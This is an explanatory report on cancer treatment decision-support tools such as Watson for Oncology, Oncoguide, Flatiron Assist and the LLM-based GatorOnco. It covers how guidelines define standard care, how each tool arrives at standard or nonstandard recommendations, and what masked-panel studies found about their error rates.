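# Cancer Treatment Decision-Support Tools: Standard and Nonstandard Recommendations, and Whether Clinicians Follow Them

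## What is a standard cancer treatment, and what does it mean to follow a recommendation?

A cancer treatment decision-support tool is software that uses a patient's details to suggest treatments to a clinician, who makes the decision. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked the options for each patient and colored them green (recommended), yellow (for consideration) or red (not recommended). Oncoguide, a Dutch web application, applies the national breast cancer guideline through a set of decision trees. Many of the tools' suggestions match the published recommendations of expert bodies, but some do not, and the clinician may accept or reject either kind. Studies of how clinicians respond to these suggestions use words like "standard" and "concordant" rather loosely, so this section defines them first.

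### How clinicians choose a treatment

The choice of treatment depends first on the tumor's type (the organ and the kind of cell it grew from) and its stage, which runs from I for a small local tumor to IV for one that has spread to distant organs. Type and stage largely determine whether cure is a realistic aim and whether surgery, radiation or drugs come first. Biomarkers, which are measurable features such as a hormone receptor or a gene mutation, help doctors judge which drugs are likely to work. The choice also depends on the patient's general fitness, other illnesses, kidney and liver function, earlier treatments, and wishes.

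The breast cancer module of Watson for Oncology held 270 such attributes, according to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a study at a Bangkok hospital. A single attribute can change which treatment is preferred. For a 75-year-old with stage IIB lung cancer, the tool and the treating clinician chose regimens that differed only in the platinum drug, cisplatin or carboplatin. A panel of oncologists found both acceptable but preferred carboplatin because it is easier on the kidneys at that age.

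A guideline is a set of treatment recommendations published by an expert body. The most widely used ones in the United States come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of 33 cancer centers. According to NCCN's *About Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 63 panels with more than 1,900 clinicians and researchers write and revise the guidelines. The core of each guideline is a flowchart. The reader follows its branches for stage, biomarkers and so on to a box that often lists several options. The panels deliberately list the range of appropriate treatments and leave the clinician room to choose.

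A pathway is narrower than a guideline. A medical practice, software vendor or insurer selects a short list of preferred treatments from the guideline's options. A clinician who chooses a guideline option that isn't on that list has departed from the pathway but is still giving standard treatment.

A tumor board is a meeting of cancer specialists who agree on a treatment recommendation for a patient. The board can consider things that a flowchart leaves out, such as the patient's wishes or a second illness. Hendriks, Verbeek and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical decision trees support systematic evaluation of multidisciplinary team recommendations*, compared the recommendations of one Dutch hospital's board with the Oncoguide decision trees, using the records of 394 women with breast cancer. For 171 of them, the guideline allowed either surgery or drugs as the first treatment, but the board's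 report mentioned both options in only 55 cases. In the other cases, the board may have thought one option was plainly better for that woman, or the hospital may have had an internal agreement not to use the other. The board may also have discussed an option without writing it down, and the records are not detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Degrees of "standard"

Here, a recommendation is standard if the applicable guideline lists the recommended treatment for that patient's situation. Under NCCN's grading, being standard is a matter of degree, because each listed treatment has a category that combines the strength of the evidence with the share of the panel that supports it.

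| Category | Evidence | Panel support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level | At least 85% |
| 2A | Lower-level | At least 85% |
| 2B | Lower-level | At least 50%, under 85% |
| 3 | Any level | Major disagreement |

*Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* (Glaus, Meier and colleagues, 2026) gives these thresholds. *Prostate Cancer Biomarkers with a Focus on Galectin-3* reprints wording that defines "high-level" as at least one large randomized (phase III) trial or robust pooled analyses of several trials.

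*Category of evidence and consensus underlying National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines* (2020) found that, of 1,818 recommendations for common cancers in the 2019 guidelines, 7% were category 1, 87% were 2A, 6% were 2B and almost none were category 3. Recommendations with no stated category are 2A by default. So most of what counts as standard cancer care in the US rests on near-unanimous expert opinion about evidence that the experts themselves rate as less than high-level.

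The 2A label also covers very different kinds of evidence. Glaus and colleagues examined what new cancer drugs had been compared with in trials, across 110 uses. When the only support was a single-arm trial, which has no comparison group, 97% of the recommendations were 2A. When a trial had compared the drug with the treatment that a German assessment body considers the right comparator, 52% were still 2A. Both fruquintinib for colorectal cancer, which had such a comparative trial, and elranatamab for multiple myeloma, which had a single-arm trial, are 2A. A clinician or a tool that uses only the category cannot detect this difference in evidence.

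In addition to the categories, NCCN panels sort most drug treatments into three preference tiers, described in The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Include Categories of Preference*. "Preferred" options have the best efficacy, safety and evidence and, where appropriate, affordability. "Other recommended" options may work somewhat less well, be more toxic, rest on less mature data, or cost significantly more for similar outcomes. "Useful in certain circumstances" options are for selected groups of patients. NCCN considers the options in all three tiers appropriate.

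A grade applies to a treatment in a particular situation, so the same drugs can have different grades in similar situations. For example, the ASCO Post's *2026 NCCN Clinical Practice Guidelines in Oncology Key Updates Across Tumor Types* reports that for prostate cancer with a BRCA2 mutation, hormone therapy plus niraparib and abiraterone is "useful in certain circumstances" when the cancer has spread widely, and a category 2B choice when it has spread less.

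Money follows the grades. Well over 85% of Americans have insurance plans that use the NCCN guidelines, and most such plans cover categories 1 and 2A while only some cover 2B, according to Freedman-Cass (2025), in *The Room Where It Happens*, a presentation from NCCN itself. A 2B recommendation is therefore standard in the sense used here and may still leave the patient with a bill. (Courts use a separate measure, the legal standard of care, for which guidelines are evidence but not the definition.)

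### Why a recommendation may be nonstandard

A nonstandard recommendation is one for a treatment, dose or sequence that the applicable guideline does not list for the patient's situation. Such a recommendation may be good or bad, and it can be nonstandard for at least four quite different reasons.

New evidence can appear before guidelines reflect it. NCCN panels hold a full meeting once a year and usually publish the result three to six months later, with interim updates for important trials or drug approvals. OncLive's *Experts Unpack the Most Notable NCCN Guideline Changes Heading Into 2026* reports that in 2025 the colon cancer panel added chemotherapy plus the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab for stage III tumors with a defect in DNA repair, based on the ATOMIC trial. The same round of changes moved two older options for these patients, capecitabine and 5-FU, from 2A down to 2B. If a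 tool had suggested the atezolizumab combination on the day the ATOMIC results came out, that suggestion would have been nonstandard until the update appeared and standard afterward.

A recommendation may also fit the individual patient more closely than the guideline does. NCCN writes for most patients in a given situation, and its panels may leave out situations that they expect in fewer than 5% of cases. For a patient in one of those omitted situations, any recommendation, even the best one, is nonstandard by definition. The guideline covers other patients' situations, but their age or a failing organ is a reason to use a lower dose or a different drug than it lists. These suggestions are hard to check, and NCCN acknowledges that for some clinical situations no meaningful data exist and care has to rest on experience.

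Whether a treatment is standard also depends on the country. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of bevacizumab for HER2-negative metastatic breast cancer, because the drug delayed the cancer's growth but did not lengthen patients' lives. The Japanese Breast Cancer Society reviewed nine randomized trials, accepted that survival did not improve, and still recommended the drug, with 34 of 35 votes. Hakariya, Ozaki and Tanimoto (2025), who recount this history in *US FDA–accelerated approvals and subsequent withdrawals*, think the regulators disagreed mostly about which outcome to count and how much risk to tolerate. A tool that follows the Japanese guideline would routinely suggest bevacizumab, but the same suggestion would be nonstandard in any country whose guideline omits the drug. Standards can also differ between hospitals. The Bangkok panel, for example,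 defined an "acceptable" treatment as one that complied with the hospital's own practices.

Finally, the recommendation may be a mistake. The Bangkok panel noted that Watson for Oncology offered an out-of-date treatment for a patient with stage III rectal cancer. Watson also offered fulvestrant and palbociclib for a patient with advanced breast cancer who, in the panel's judgment, could not tolerate drug treatment of that kind at all. The second case shows that a standard treatment, one the guideline lists for a given tumor, can still be wrong for a particular patient.

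### Off-label is a different matter

Off-label use means giving an approved drug for a disease, at a dose or to a patient group that its approved labeling doesn't cover. Drug regulators approve the labeling, but guideline panels make their own decisions, so "off-label" doesn't mean "outside the guideline", though people often use it that way. The National Cancer Institute's *Off-Label Drug Use in Cancer Treatment* explains why labeling and guidelines differ so often in cancer. Many drugs work against several cancers, clinicians give them in too many combinations for the FDA to approve each one, and a manufacturer may see no profit in paying for the studies that a new approval requires.

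Sorafenib has a use that is both off-label and standard. The FDA approved the drug for kidney cancer in 2005. Two randomized trials later found that sorafenib maintenance treatment reduced relapse and death in patients with acute myeloid leukemia whose cells carry the FLT3-ITD mutation. The manufacturer did not ask for approval of this use. A Belgian nonprofit, the Anticancer Fund, sent the trial evidence to NCCN instead, and in 2021 the NCCN panel voted unanimously to add the use (Crittenden, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024, *Pathways for non-manufacturers to drive generic drug repurposing for cancer*).

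Romidepsin in Japan is an example of the reverse. The Japanese regulator approved it for peripheral T-cell lymphoma in 2017, but Hakariya and colleagues did not find it among the Japanese hematology society's recommendations. If a tool suggested romidepsin for this lymphoma in Japan, the recommendation would be on-label but off-guideline.

Off-label recommendations are common in the guidelines. One group of researchers counted 44 among 113 NCCN recommendations and called the evidence for them weak. *Level of evidence used in recommendations by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network*, a re-analysis co-written by NCCN staff, reported in response that 14 of the 44 had since gained FDA approval, support from randomized trials, or both. This is a fair reply for those 14, but the other 30 still have to be argued case by case.

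### Agreeing with a tool, following it, and being changed by it

Concordance is the share of cases in which the tool's recommendation matches the clinicians' choice, whether or not they saw the recommendation. Adherence is the share of recommendations that clinicians carry out after seeing them. The change rate is the share of cases in which clinicians change their earlier decision after seeing the recommendation.

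Concordance is the easiest to measure, because researchers can run old cases through the tool and compare its recommendations with the treatments clinicians chose. Suwanvecho and colleagues did this, but the Bangkok clinicians had chosen their treatments without seeing the tool, so the result cannot show whether the tool influenced them. Concordance also depends on what counts as a match. The researchers accepted only green options, although the system classed yellow options as acceptable too. Concordance also varies widely by decision. In the Dutch study, the board agreed with the guideline's decision trees in 98% of cases on whether to order an MRI scan, in 67% on drugs before surgery, and in 4% on immediate breast reconstruction. The last figure came from only 46 patients, and for 42 of them the board had departed from the guideline without recording why.

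Concordance has a deeper problem, which Suwanvecho and colleagues raise themselves. It treats the clinician's decision as the correct answer, but tools are built partly because clinicians don't always make the best decision.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose clinicians write down a treatment plan for each of 100 patients and only then see the tool's recommendation. In 85 cases the plan already matches the recommendation, and the clinicians keep it. In the other 15, they switch to the tool's choice in 5 and keep their own plan in 10.

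| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance before seeing the tool | 85 of 100 | 85% |
| Final agreement, here also adherence | 85 + 5 of 100 | 90% |
| Change rate | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| Disagreements that ended with the tool's choice | 5 of 15 | 33% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that clinicians follow the tool 90% of the time, even if it made no difference to 95 out of 100 patients. Of the 90 patients whose treatment matched the recommendation, 85 would have received that treatment anyway. A study that records only the final decision cannot distinguish them from the 5 whose treatment changed because of the tool.

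The four figures don't measure whether the switches were right. If the tool had the better treatment in the 5 cases where the clinician switched, and the clinician had the better one in the 10 where the plan stood, then all 15 disagreements ended with the better treatment. If the clinicians instead gave up 5 good plans and kept 10 inferior ones, all 15 ended with the worse treatment, yet every number in the table would be the same. Telling these situations apart requires judging the treatments themselves, either from how the patients fared or through experts who do not know which choice came from the tool.

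The 85 agreements were not necessarily successes either. In the rectal cancer case from Bangkok, the panel found the tool's treatment out of date, and the clinician's was out of date too.

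## How does a tool arrive at a standard or a nonstandard recommendation?

Every decision-support tool combines a description of the patient with a source of medical knowledge. The source may be a guideline rewritten as rules, the judgment of doctors at one hospital, the records of past patients, or the text used to train a language model. This source largely determines when the tool departs from the guideline. It also affects whether the clinician can notice a departure, because software that doesn't use a guideline cannot label its suggestions as departures from one.

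### Rule-based tools

An early design turns the guideline into a decision tree. *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* (Delourme, Redjdal and colleagues, 2025) describes OncoDoc2, a French tool for breast cancer that has not spread to distant organs. Its tree uses 69 clinical parameters, such as whether the tumor has estrogen receptors or whether the patient has a reason to avoid a certain class of chemotherapy. The clinician answers a question about one parameter, and the answer determines the next question. Each of the 2,305 possible paths ends in the treatments recommended for patients who fit that description. The tumor board at Tenon Hospital in Paris used OncoDoc2 from February 2007 to October 2009, but usability problems ended its routine use.

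A much smaller tree, invented here for colon cancer, is enough to show how departures arise. Suppose a surgeon has removed a patient's stage III colon tumor, and the laboratory finds that the tumor's cells have lost mismatch repair, the machinery that corrects copying errors in DNA. This is the group for which the NCCN panel added chemotherapy plus atezolizumab in 2025. A simplified tree might run as follows:

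1. Is the cancer in the colon? If yes, go to 2.
2. Is it stage III? If yes, go to 3.
3. Has a surgeon removed the tumor? If yes, go to 4.
4. Is mismatch repair deficient? If yes, recommend chemotherapy plus atezolizumab. If no, recommend chemotherapy alone.

If the four answers are correct, the tree gives a standard recommendation. If the laboratory result hasn't arrived, the tree stops at question 4 until someone answers it. A hurried clinician might answer "no" because most colon tumors repair DNA normally, and the tree would then return chemotherapy alone. The opposite mistake produces a nonstandard recommendation. If a tumor repairs DNA normally but the clinician answers "yes", the tree returns the atezolizumab combination, which the guideline doesn't list for that patient. In both cases the software applies the guideline correctly to a wrong answer about the tumor.

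Longer trees leave more room for such slips. Delourme and colleagues tested small language models in place of the clinician who answers OncoDoc2's questions. For 30 patients, the models' answers matched the clinicians' about 76% of the time, but the tree gave the same recommendation for only one patient and a comparable one for four. Much of this gap arises because errors compound over many questions. In the researchers' larger sample of 200 patients, the tree required about 16 answers per patient. If each answer independently has a 76% chance of being right, the chance that all 16 are right is 0.76^16, or about 1%. At 95% per answer, it is only 44%. These figures are rough, because real answers aren't independent and different paths can end in the same treatment. The models also dated from 2023 and 2024 and were much weaker than current ones. But errors compound for anyone who answers the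 questions, including clinicians.

Departures can also come from the rules themselves. A tree that copies the guideline has no branch for patients in the rare situations that NCCN's panels leave out. Rules can also be local. OncoDoc2 follows CancerEst, which *Characteristics and impact of interventions to support healthcare providers’ compliance* describes as a local guideline, so a recommendation could be standard at Tenon but absent from NCCN's list. Rules also go out of date. A colon cancer tree written before the 2025 change would still give the patient in the example a standard recommendation, such as capecitabine alone, but it would omit the new option and show capecitabine's old grade of 2A instead of 2B.

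Some rule-based tools use data from past cases as well as guidelines. DESIREE, a breast cancer project that ran from 2016 to 2020, also put data on similar patients and the decisions in earlier cases into its rule engine, according to *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations*. If clinicians departed from the guideline in those earlier cases, such a tool could repeat the departures in its recommendations for new patients.

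Rule-based tools are the easiest to check. OncoDoc explains its advice by displaying the patient's path through the tree, so a clinician can find a wrong answer. The path doesn't show whether the rules have fallen behind the guideline. *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* (Lukac, Putz and colleagues, 2025) describes a more informative approach, in which Bouaud and colleagues wrote three sets of breast cancer guidelines as rules and attached a level of evidence and a level of conformance. When one tool includes several guidelines, a treatment may be standard under one and missing from another, so the label "standard" isn't much use unless it names the guideline.

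### Pathway software in the health record

Clinicians use pathway software when they order drugs. In Flatiron Assist, a US tool inside the electronic health record, the clinician picks the patient's clinical scenario from a fixed list. The software then displays drug regimens for that scenario, each with one of five labels: NCCN preferred, preferred by the local practice, preferred by both, concordant with NCCN but not preferred, or not concordant with NCCN (Maniago, Ricottone and colleagues, 2023, *Can We Fill in the Gaps?*).

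With these labels, a clinician can tell whether a departure is from the practice's pathway or from the guideline. None of the other designs described here shows this as clearly.

However, the label is reliable only if the scenario fits the patient. If a clinician assigns a patient with normal mismatch repair to the scenario for deficient repair, the tool will label the atezolizumab combination concordant. The fixed list may also lack a scenario that fits the patient, which is the missing-branch problem again.

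This design openly includes local preferences, which fill gaps in NCCN's preferences. Maniago and colleagues analyzed 16,401 orders for breast, lung and colon cancer at 12 sites in 2022. An NCCN-preferred option existed for 58.5% of orders at sites that displayed NCCN's preferences, while a preferred option existed for 71.1% at sites that displayed their own lists. The researchers all worked for Flatiron, which sells the tool, and they present the higher figure as an advantage of custom lists. Custom lists do give clearer guidance, but a practice can always name a favorite where NCCN considers several options equally good, and naming one adds no evidence that it is better.

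The labels also cover only orders that go through the software. Maniago and colleagues warn that clinicians may use it when they expect their choice to match and bypass it when they don't. In that case, the orders most likely to be nonstandard would never receive a label.

Some pathway programs also require clinicians to give a reason for an off-pathway order. Without one, the off-pathway label doesn't show whether the clinician ordered it because the patient's kidneys were failing or because the clinician had missed an update. Such a requirement would have accounted for the Dutch tumor board's unexplained departures on breast reconstruction.

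### Watson for Oncology and the preferences of one hospital

IBM's Watson for Oncology is no longer in use, but hospitals in several countries used it and researchers studied it more than any other tool of its kind. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a study of 250 patients, lists its inputs as the patient's fitness, symptoms, stage, laboratory results, earlier treatment, scans and pathology. Where a hospital had not linked Watson to its records, someone had to type these in. At one Florida hospital, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering the information, then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson".

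The treatments then appeared in the three colored tiers. (Some accounts say the middle color was orange, not yellow.) A 2017 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, describes how a treatment came to be green. A couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York decided which patient characteristics the system needed and which treatments it should recommend.

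STAT's reporters sat in on a training session for bladder cancer, where three of the hospital's oncologists and a team of IBM engineers discussed patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The options included removing the bladder, which the surgeon said seldom cured such patients, and giving more chemotherapy, this time with radiation. The group had little evidence for either but had to assign each one a color in the software. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said the radiation oncologist, Marisa Kollmeier. They made their choices and went on to the next scenario.

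Later sessions were to add cases of real patients from the hospital, to reinforce the choices by repetition. According to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), the hospital's experts reviewed and scored Watson's options in more than 550 breast cancer test cases, and the developers fed the scores back into the system. The training did not use the patients' outcomes, so Watson learned to reproduce what Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred, whether or not their patients had lived longer than similar patients elsewhere. It displayed those preferences to doctors in other countries as "recommended".

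Watson also searched the medical literature and displayed relevant articles with each recommendation. The articles supported a choice that Watson's training had already determined, but a clinician could easily think the choice was based on them. Some staff at the Florida hospital described Watson's advice as a worldwide consultation.

Other sources give guidelines a larger role. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, describes a knowledge base derived mainly from NCCN guidelines and the hospital's expertise. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* describes software that selected treatments from consensus guidelines and refined the selection through the hospital's training. The accounts overlap in practice, because the doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering said they followed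 the evidence where it existed, and much of what they preferred must have been in the guidelines anyway. But STAT's account of what green meant is more convincing, because its reporters watched the doctors assign the colors, and McNamara and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM, also define "recommended" as the hospital's preferred approach.

*Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* defines "recommended" differently, as a treatment with strong evidence behind it. A clinician who relied on that definition would have misread a green option for the bladder cancer patients.

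If the tiers reflected one hospital's habits, doctors who had trained or worked there should agree with them more often. McNamara and colleagues found a hint of this among three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey. The one who had once practiced at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose Watson's green option in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for the other two. The difference could easily be chance, since only one of the doctors had worked there and the P value was 0.1. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, didn't dispute the bias and called it "very unapologetic". He argued that the hospital's vast experience was the next best thing to randomized trials, and that doctors who rarely saw a given cancer should have access to it. That is a reasonable argument for sharing expert opinion, as long as the doctors who receive it know that it is opinion.

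The colors did not directly show whether a guideline listed the treatment. A yellow option could be a standard treatment that the New York doctors liked less, and a green one could be missing from the guideline in the user's own country. The clinician had to look up the guideline separately to find a departure from it.

Watson returned no recommendation when a user entered a type of case it did not support, such as a lung cancer patient with an isolated metastasis. New evidence was harder to handle. The colorectal study reports updates every one to two months, but Mark Kris, who led the training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, told STAT that updating had been a struggle. A presentation at one conference had changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, while Watson needed new literature and new cases before it could be updated.

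IBM withdrew Watson for Oncology around the end of 2020. Lohr (2021), in the New York Times article *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, reports that IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020 and "also shelved" Watson for Oncology, which gives a firm date only for the genomics product. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* dates the end to 2022, when IBM sold its Watson Health business to a private equity firm. IBM may have stopped offering the tool before it sold the business, which would make both accounts right.

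The reason for the withdrawal is less certain than the date. Lohr writes that Watson for Genomics was not useful or flexible enough to succeed as a product, but gives no separate reason for Watson for Oncology. He describes IBM as cutting back an expensive health business, so the decision seems likely to have been commercial. Accounts of the withdrawal sometimes mention the $62 million that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent on a different Watson product, Oncology Expert Advisor, which the center abandoned in 2016.

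### Tools that predict outcomes

A tool can also predict the patient's outcome under each treatment and recommend the treatment with the best predicted outcome. Lukac and colleagues describe such a system, built by Jin and colleagues for women who have had a breast removed and may need radiotherapy. It applies to women with hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative tumors of up to 5 cm that have spread to nearby lymph nodes but no further. Jin's group trained a neural network to predict survival using records from SEER, a US cancer registry program. For each new patient, the network predicts survival with and without radiotherapy, and the system bases its recommendation on the difference.

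A method like this can depart from guidelines by design. A guideline gives one recommendation for a whole group of patients, and the prediction is meant to identify the patients in that group for whom it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network predicts 91% survival with radiotherapy and 90% without. Whether the tool recommends radiotherapy then depends on the minimum benefit its developers have set, not on the guideline. It will recommend radiotherapy if they accept any predicted benefit, but not if they require a benefit of two percentage points.

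The comparison between the two predictions is the weak point, because doctors decided which women in the registry received radiotherapy and may have chosen those who were fitter or whose cancers looked more dangerous. A network can predict survival well in both groups and still give a wrong estimate of how much radiotherapy contributed. Jin and colleagues found that their network predicted survival better than Cox regression, the conventional statistical method, but this tests only the predictions themselves, and good advice also requires the difference between them to be accurate.

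Dose-finding tools apply the same idea to a range of doses. They weigh predicted tumor control against predicted side effects, and researchers have tested one that proposes a new radiation dose partway through treatment. The developers must decide which outcomes count and how much. Two tools that made the same accurate predictions could still disagree about bevacizumab for metastatic breast cancer, as people have. A tool that maximized the time until the cancer grew would favor the drug, while one that maximized survival would not.

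Drug-matching tools also depart from guidelines, because they use links between mutations and drugs reported in research papers. Such a link can appear in a paper long before any guideline lists the drug for that cancer, and many never reach a guideline. Watson for Genomics grew out of work with the University of North Carolina, where IBM's software scanned many thousands of papers and linked the gene mutations they mentioned to a patient's genetic profile. Lohr reports that it could sometimes identify treatments the physicians might have missed.

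A predicted survival rate or a matched mutation doesn't tell the clinician whether the treatment is standard. A combined display from IBM and the data company Cota showed Watson's guideline-like tiers alongside the treatments that similar patients had received and those patients' survival after one and three years. But the tiers were Memorial Sloan Kettering's, so the clinician still had no direct comparison with a guideline.

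### Large language models

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt. Used alone, it generates a treatment plan from a written summary of the patient. It draws on its training text, which can include current and superseded guidelines, guidelines from several countries, and opinion. This text has a cutoff date, so the model may already be behind the guidelines when it is released to the public (Lukac et al.). An LLM whose training text ended before the 2025 colon cancer trial could not recommend the atezolizumab combination based on that trial. LLMs can also get settled matters wrong. In a pilot study of ten patients with early breast cancer, ChatGPT recommended antibody therapy for tumors that had too little of the HER2 protein to need it.

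Developers often add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of guideline passages and puts the relevant ones into the model's input. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) offers an assistant of this kind, which answers clinicians' questions from the society's guidelines.

GatorOnco, a prototype for colorectal cancer from the University of Florida, is a more elaborate version. To build it, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026, *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*) rewrote the flowcharts in NCCN's guideline PDFs as stepwise rules and split the text into passages of roughly 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Each passage has tags for features such as cancer type, stage and mismatch-repair status. When GatorOnco receives a patient's notes, it breaks the case into smaller questions and generates a search request. The software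 then pauses text generation, finds the best-matching passages and adds them to the model's input. The model resumes and can search again before it writes the plan. Developers call a system "agentic" when the model controls when it uses tools such as this search.

The colon cancer patient from the earlier example, whose tumor has deficient mismatch repair, might fare as follows with a tool of this type.

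| What the tool has | Passages the search finds | Likely recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, current guideline | Stage III, deficient repair | Chemotherapy plus atezolizumab |
| No repair result in the notes | Stage III, both deficient and normal repair | Either treatment, depending on what the model assumes |
| Repair result wrongly given as normal | Stage III, normal repair | Chemotherapy without atezolizumab |
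| Full record, guideline from before the 2025 change | Older passage on stage III | An older option such as capecitabine, cited as category 2A |

The missing result is more dangerous with an LLM than with the decision tree, because an LLM can write a fluent plan without it, while the tree can't continue. A developer can train or instruct the model to ask for the result or to decline. Lyu and colleagues say that before GatorOnco is used in care, it still needs, among other things, rules for deferring to the clinician when confidence is low.

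If a tumor's mismatch repair status is recorded wrongly and the search keeps only passages tagged with that status, it removes the correct passage before the model can use it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *ASCO Breakthrough* (2026) reports such a mistake in its account of a conference session about a 34-year-old Vietnamese woman with rectal cancer. Her pathology report first gave the tumor's mismatch repair as normal and later as deficient. The revision reopened the whole treatment decision and made immunotherapy an option.

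An outdated passage is probably the hardest error to catch, because the citation is genuine and the cited text matches what the model reported. A clinician can spot the problem only by checking the version number. GatorOnco uses version 4.2025 of the colon guideline and version 3.2025 of the rectal one, and its answers will reflect those versions until someone replaces the files. NCCN issued 241 updates to 88 guidelines in 2024, or nearly three per guideline. Lyu and colleagues had to do much of the conversion from PDF by hand, and they ask guideline publishers for machine-readable versions with explicit lists of changes.

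Retrieval doesn't remove the influence of the hospital that trained the model, either. During GatorOnco's training, a formula rewarded each plan according to its match with the choices of the university's oncologists:

reward = G × [1 + 0.5 × 2 × (drugs in both) / (drugs in the model's plan + drugs in the oncologists' plan)]

G is 1 if the model chose the same type of treatment as the oncologists, such as chemotherapy, and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the oncologists' regimen had three drugs and the model named two of them and no others. The fraction is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8, and the reward is 1.4 out of a possible 1.5. If the model chooses the wrong type of treatment, the reward is zero, however good its reasons. Lyu and colleagues wanted to discourage the model from inventing regimens, but this reward also discourages a sound departure if the oncologists didn't make the same one. As with Watson,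 doctors at one institution defined the right answer, although here they also corrected older treatment plans to match NCCN's standards. Five oncologists from the same institution later rated plans for 79 patients without knowing who or what had written them. They gave GatorOnco's plans about the same score for following current guidelines as the human-written plans.

Cutting a guideline into passages creates a further problem, because a passage can lose its place in the sequence of treatment. Advice on second-line drugs, for example, applies only after the first ones have failed. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CliCARE*, try to preserve the sequence. Their system turns a patient's records into a timeline of events and lists every complete route through the guideline. It then compares each step of a route with all the events on the timeline, keeps the highest similarity, and adds up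 these values:

score of a route = sum, over its steps, of the highest similarity between that step and any event in the patient's history

A second LLM step reorders the best-scoring routes by clinical plausibility, and the top one guides the recommendation. The score has no penalty for events in the wrong order, so catching such errors depends on the LLM. Longer routes can score higher than shorter ones because they have more values to add up. Some route always ranks first, even when none fits the patient. That patient could get a recommendation accompanied by a real guideline route meant for someone else, whereas Watson returned nothing for cases it did not support.

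Newer agents use other tools besides a guideline search. At the same ASCO session, Arsela Prelaj, who heads an AI laboratory at the national cancer institute in Milan, described a published system in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, coordinated web search, software for describing scans, a model that detects signs of deficient mismatch repair in images of tumor tissue, and other tools. Each tool adds another point where a recommendation can depart from the standard. If the image model is wrong about the repair status, the guideline search will accurately quote the guideline for the wrong group of patients.

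Whether a clinician can tell that a recommendation departs from guidelines depends on what the developers build around the model. An LLM used alone may call a treatment "guideline-recommended", but it generates that phrase in the same way as the rest of its answer. GatorOnco links each recommendation to the passages it retrieved, so a clinician can check the guideline version and whether the passage covers the patient. Checking takes time, and the links don't flag departures as the warning label in Flatiron Assist does. Prelaj's laboratory has an unpublished agent for immunotherapy whose treatment plans include guideline evidence, the results of predictive tools, recommended regimens and contraindications. If the plans keep the guideline evidence separate from the predictions, a clinician could at least tell when a regimen is based only on a prediction.

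## How often do the tools depart from guidelines or expert choice, and are the departures mistakes?

The error rate reported for a cancer decision-support tool depends on whether researchers compare its recommendations with a national guideline, one hospital's practice, a tumor board's decision, or the treatment the patient received. A recommendation for one patient can match some of these and differ from others. Only some studies have had doctors judge the treatments without knowing which came from the software.

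### Watson for Oncology before a masked panel

Suwanvecho and colleagues ran such a test at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They used Watson for Oncology on the cases of patients treated there in 2017 and 2018 for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer, and paired its green options with the treatments the clinicians had chosen. Four of the hospital's own oncologists then reviewed only the pairs in which the treatments differed, with the source of each treatment hidden, and agreed on a verdict.

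| Panel's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, not judged | 166 |
| Both acceptable, equally good | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, clinician's preferred | 14 |
| Only the clinician's acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |
| Total | 313 |

Watson's option was unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the clinician's in 47 (15%), including 28 pairs in which both were unacceptable. Watson's option was therefore acceptable in 76% of pairs. The paper's abstract reports 70%, but that figure leaves out the 19 pairs in which only Watson's option was acceptable.

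These rates count the 166 identical pairs as acceptable, although nobody checked whether they were. Among the 147 pairs the panel judged, Watson's option was unacceptable in 51% and the clinician's in 32%. Only Watson's option was unacceptable in 47 pairs, and only the clinician's in 19. If Watson and the clinicians were equally likely to be the one at fault, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand such studies, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

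The gap also varied by cancer. It was small in breast cancer, where 36 of Watson's options and 33 of the clinicians' were unacceptable in 126 pairs. In lung cancer the figures were 24 and 9 in 88 pairs, and in colon cancer they were 11 and 3 in 70 pairs. For stage IV disease across all four cancers, Watson's option was unacceptable in 31% of pairs and the clinician's in 16%.

None of these figures measures how often recommendations were nonstandard, because "acceptable" meant compliant with the hospital's own practices. The panel could reject a treatment that NCCN lists, so an "unacceptable" option was not always dangerous. The panel also considered cost. For one patient with stage IV lung cancer, it preferred Watson's drug, alectinib, to the clinician's crizotinib because alectinib was more affordable.

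The definition probably favored the clinicians, because their own hospital's practices set the standard. But the panel met in 2019, so a treatment that was normal in 2017 could fall short of the standard because practice had changed. The researchers excluded cases in which more than one green option differed from the clinician's choice, to keep the panel from guessing which treatments were Watson's. Disagreement was therefore probably more common than the table shows. IBM paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

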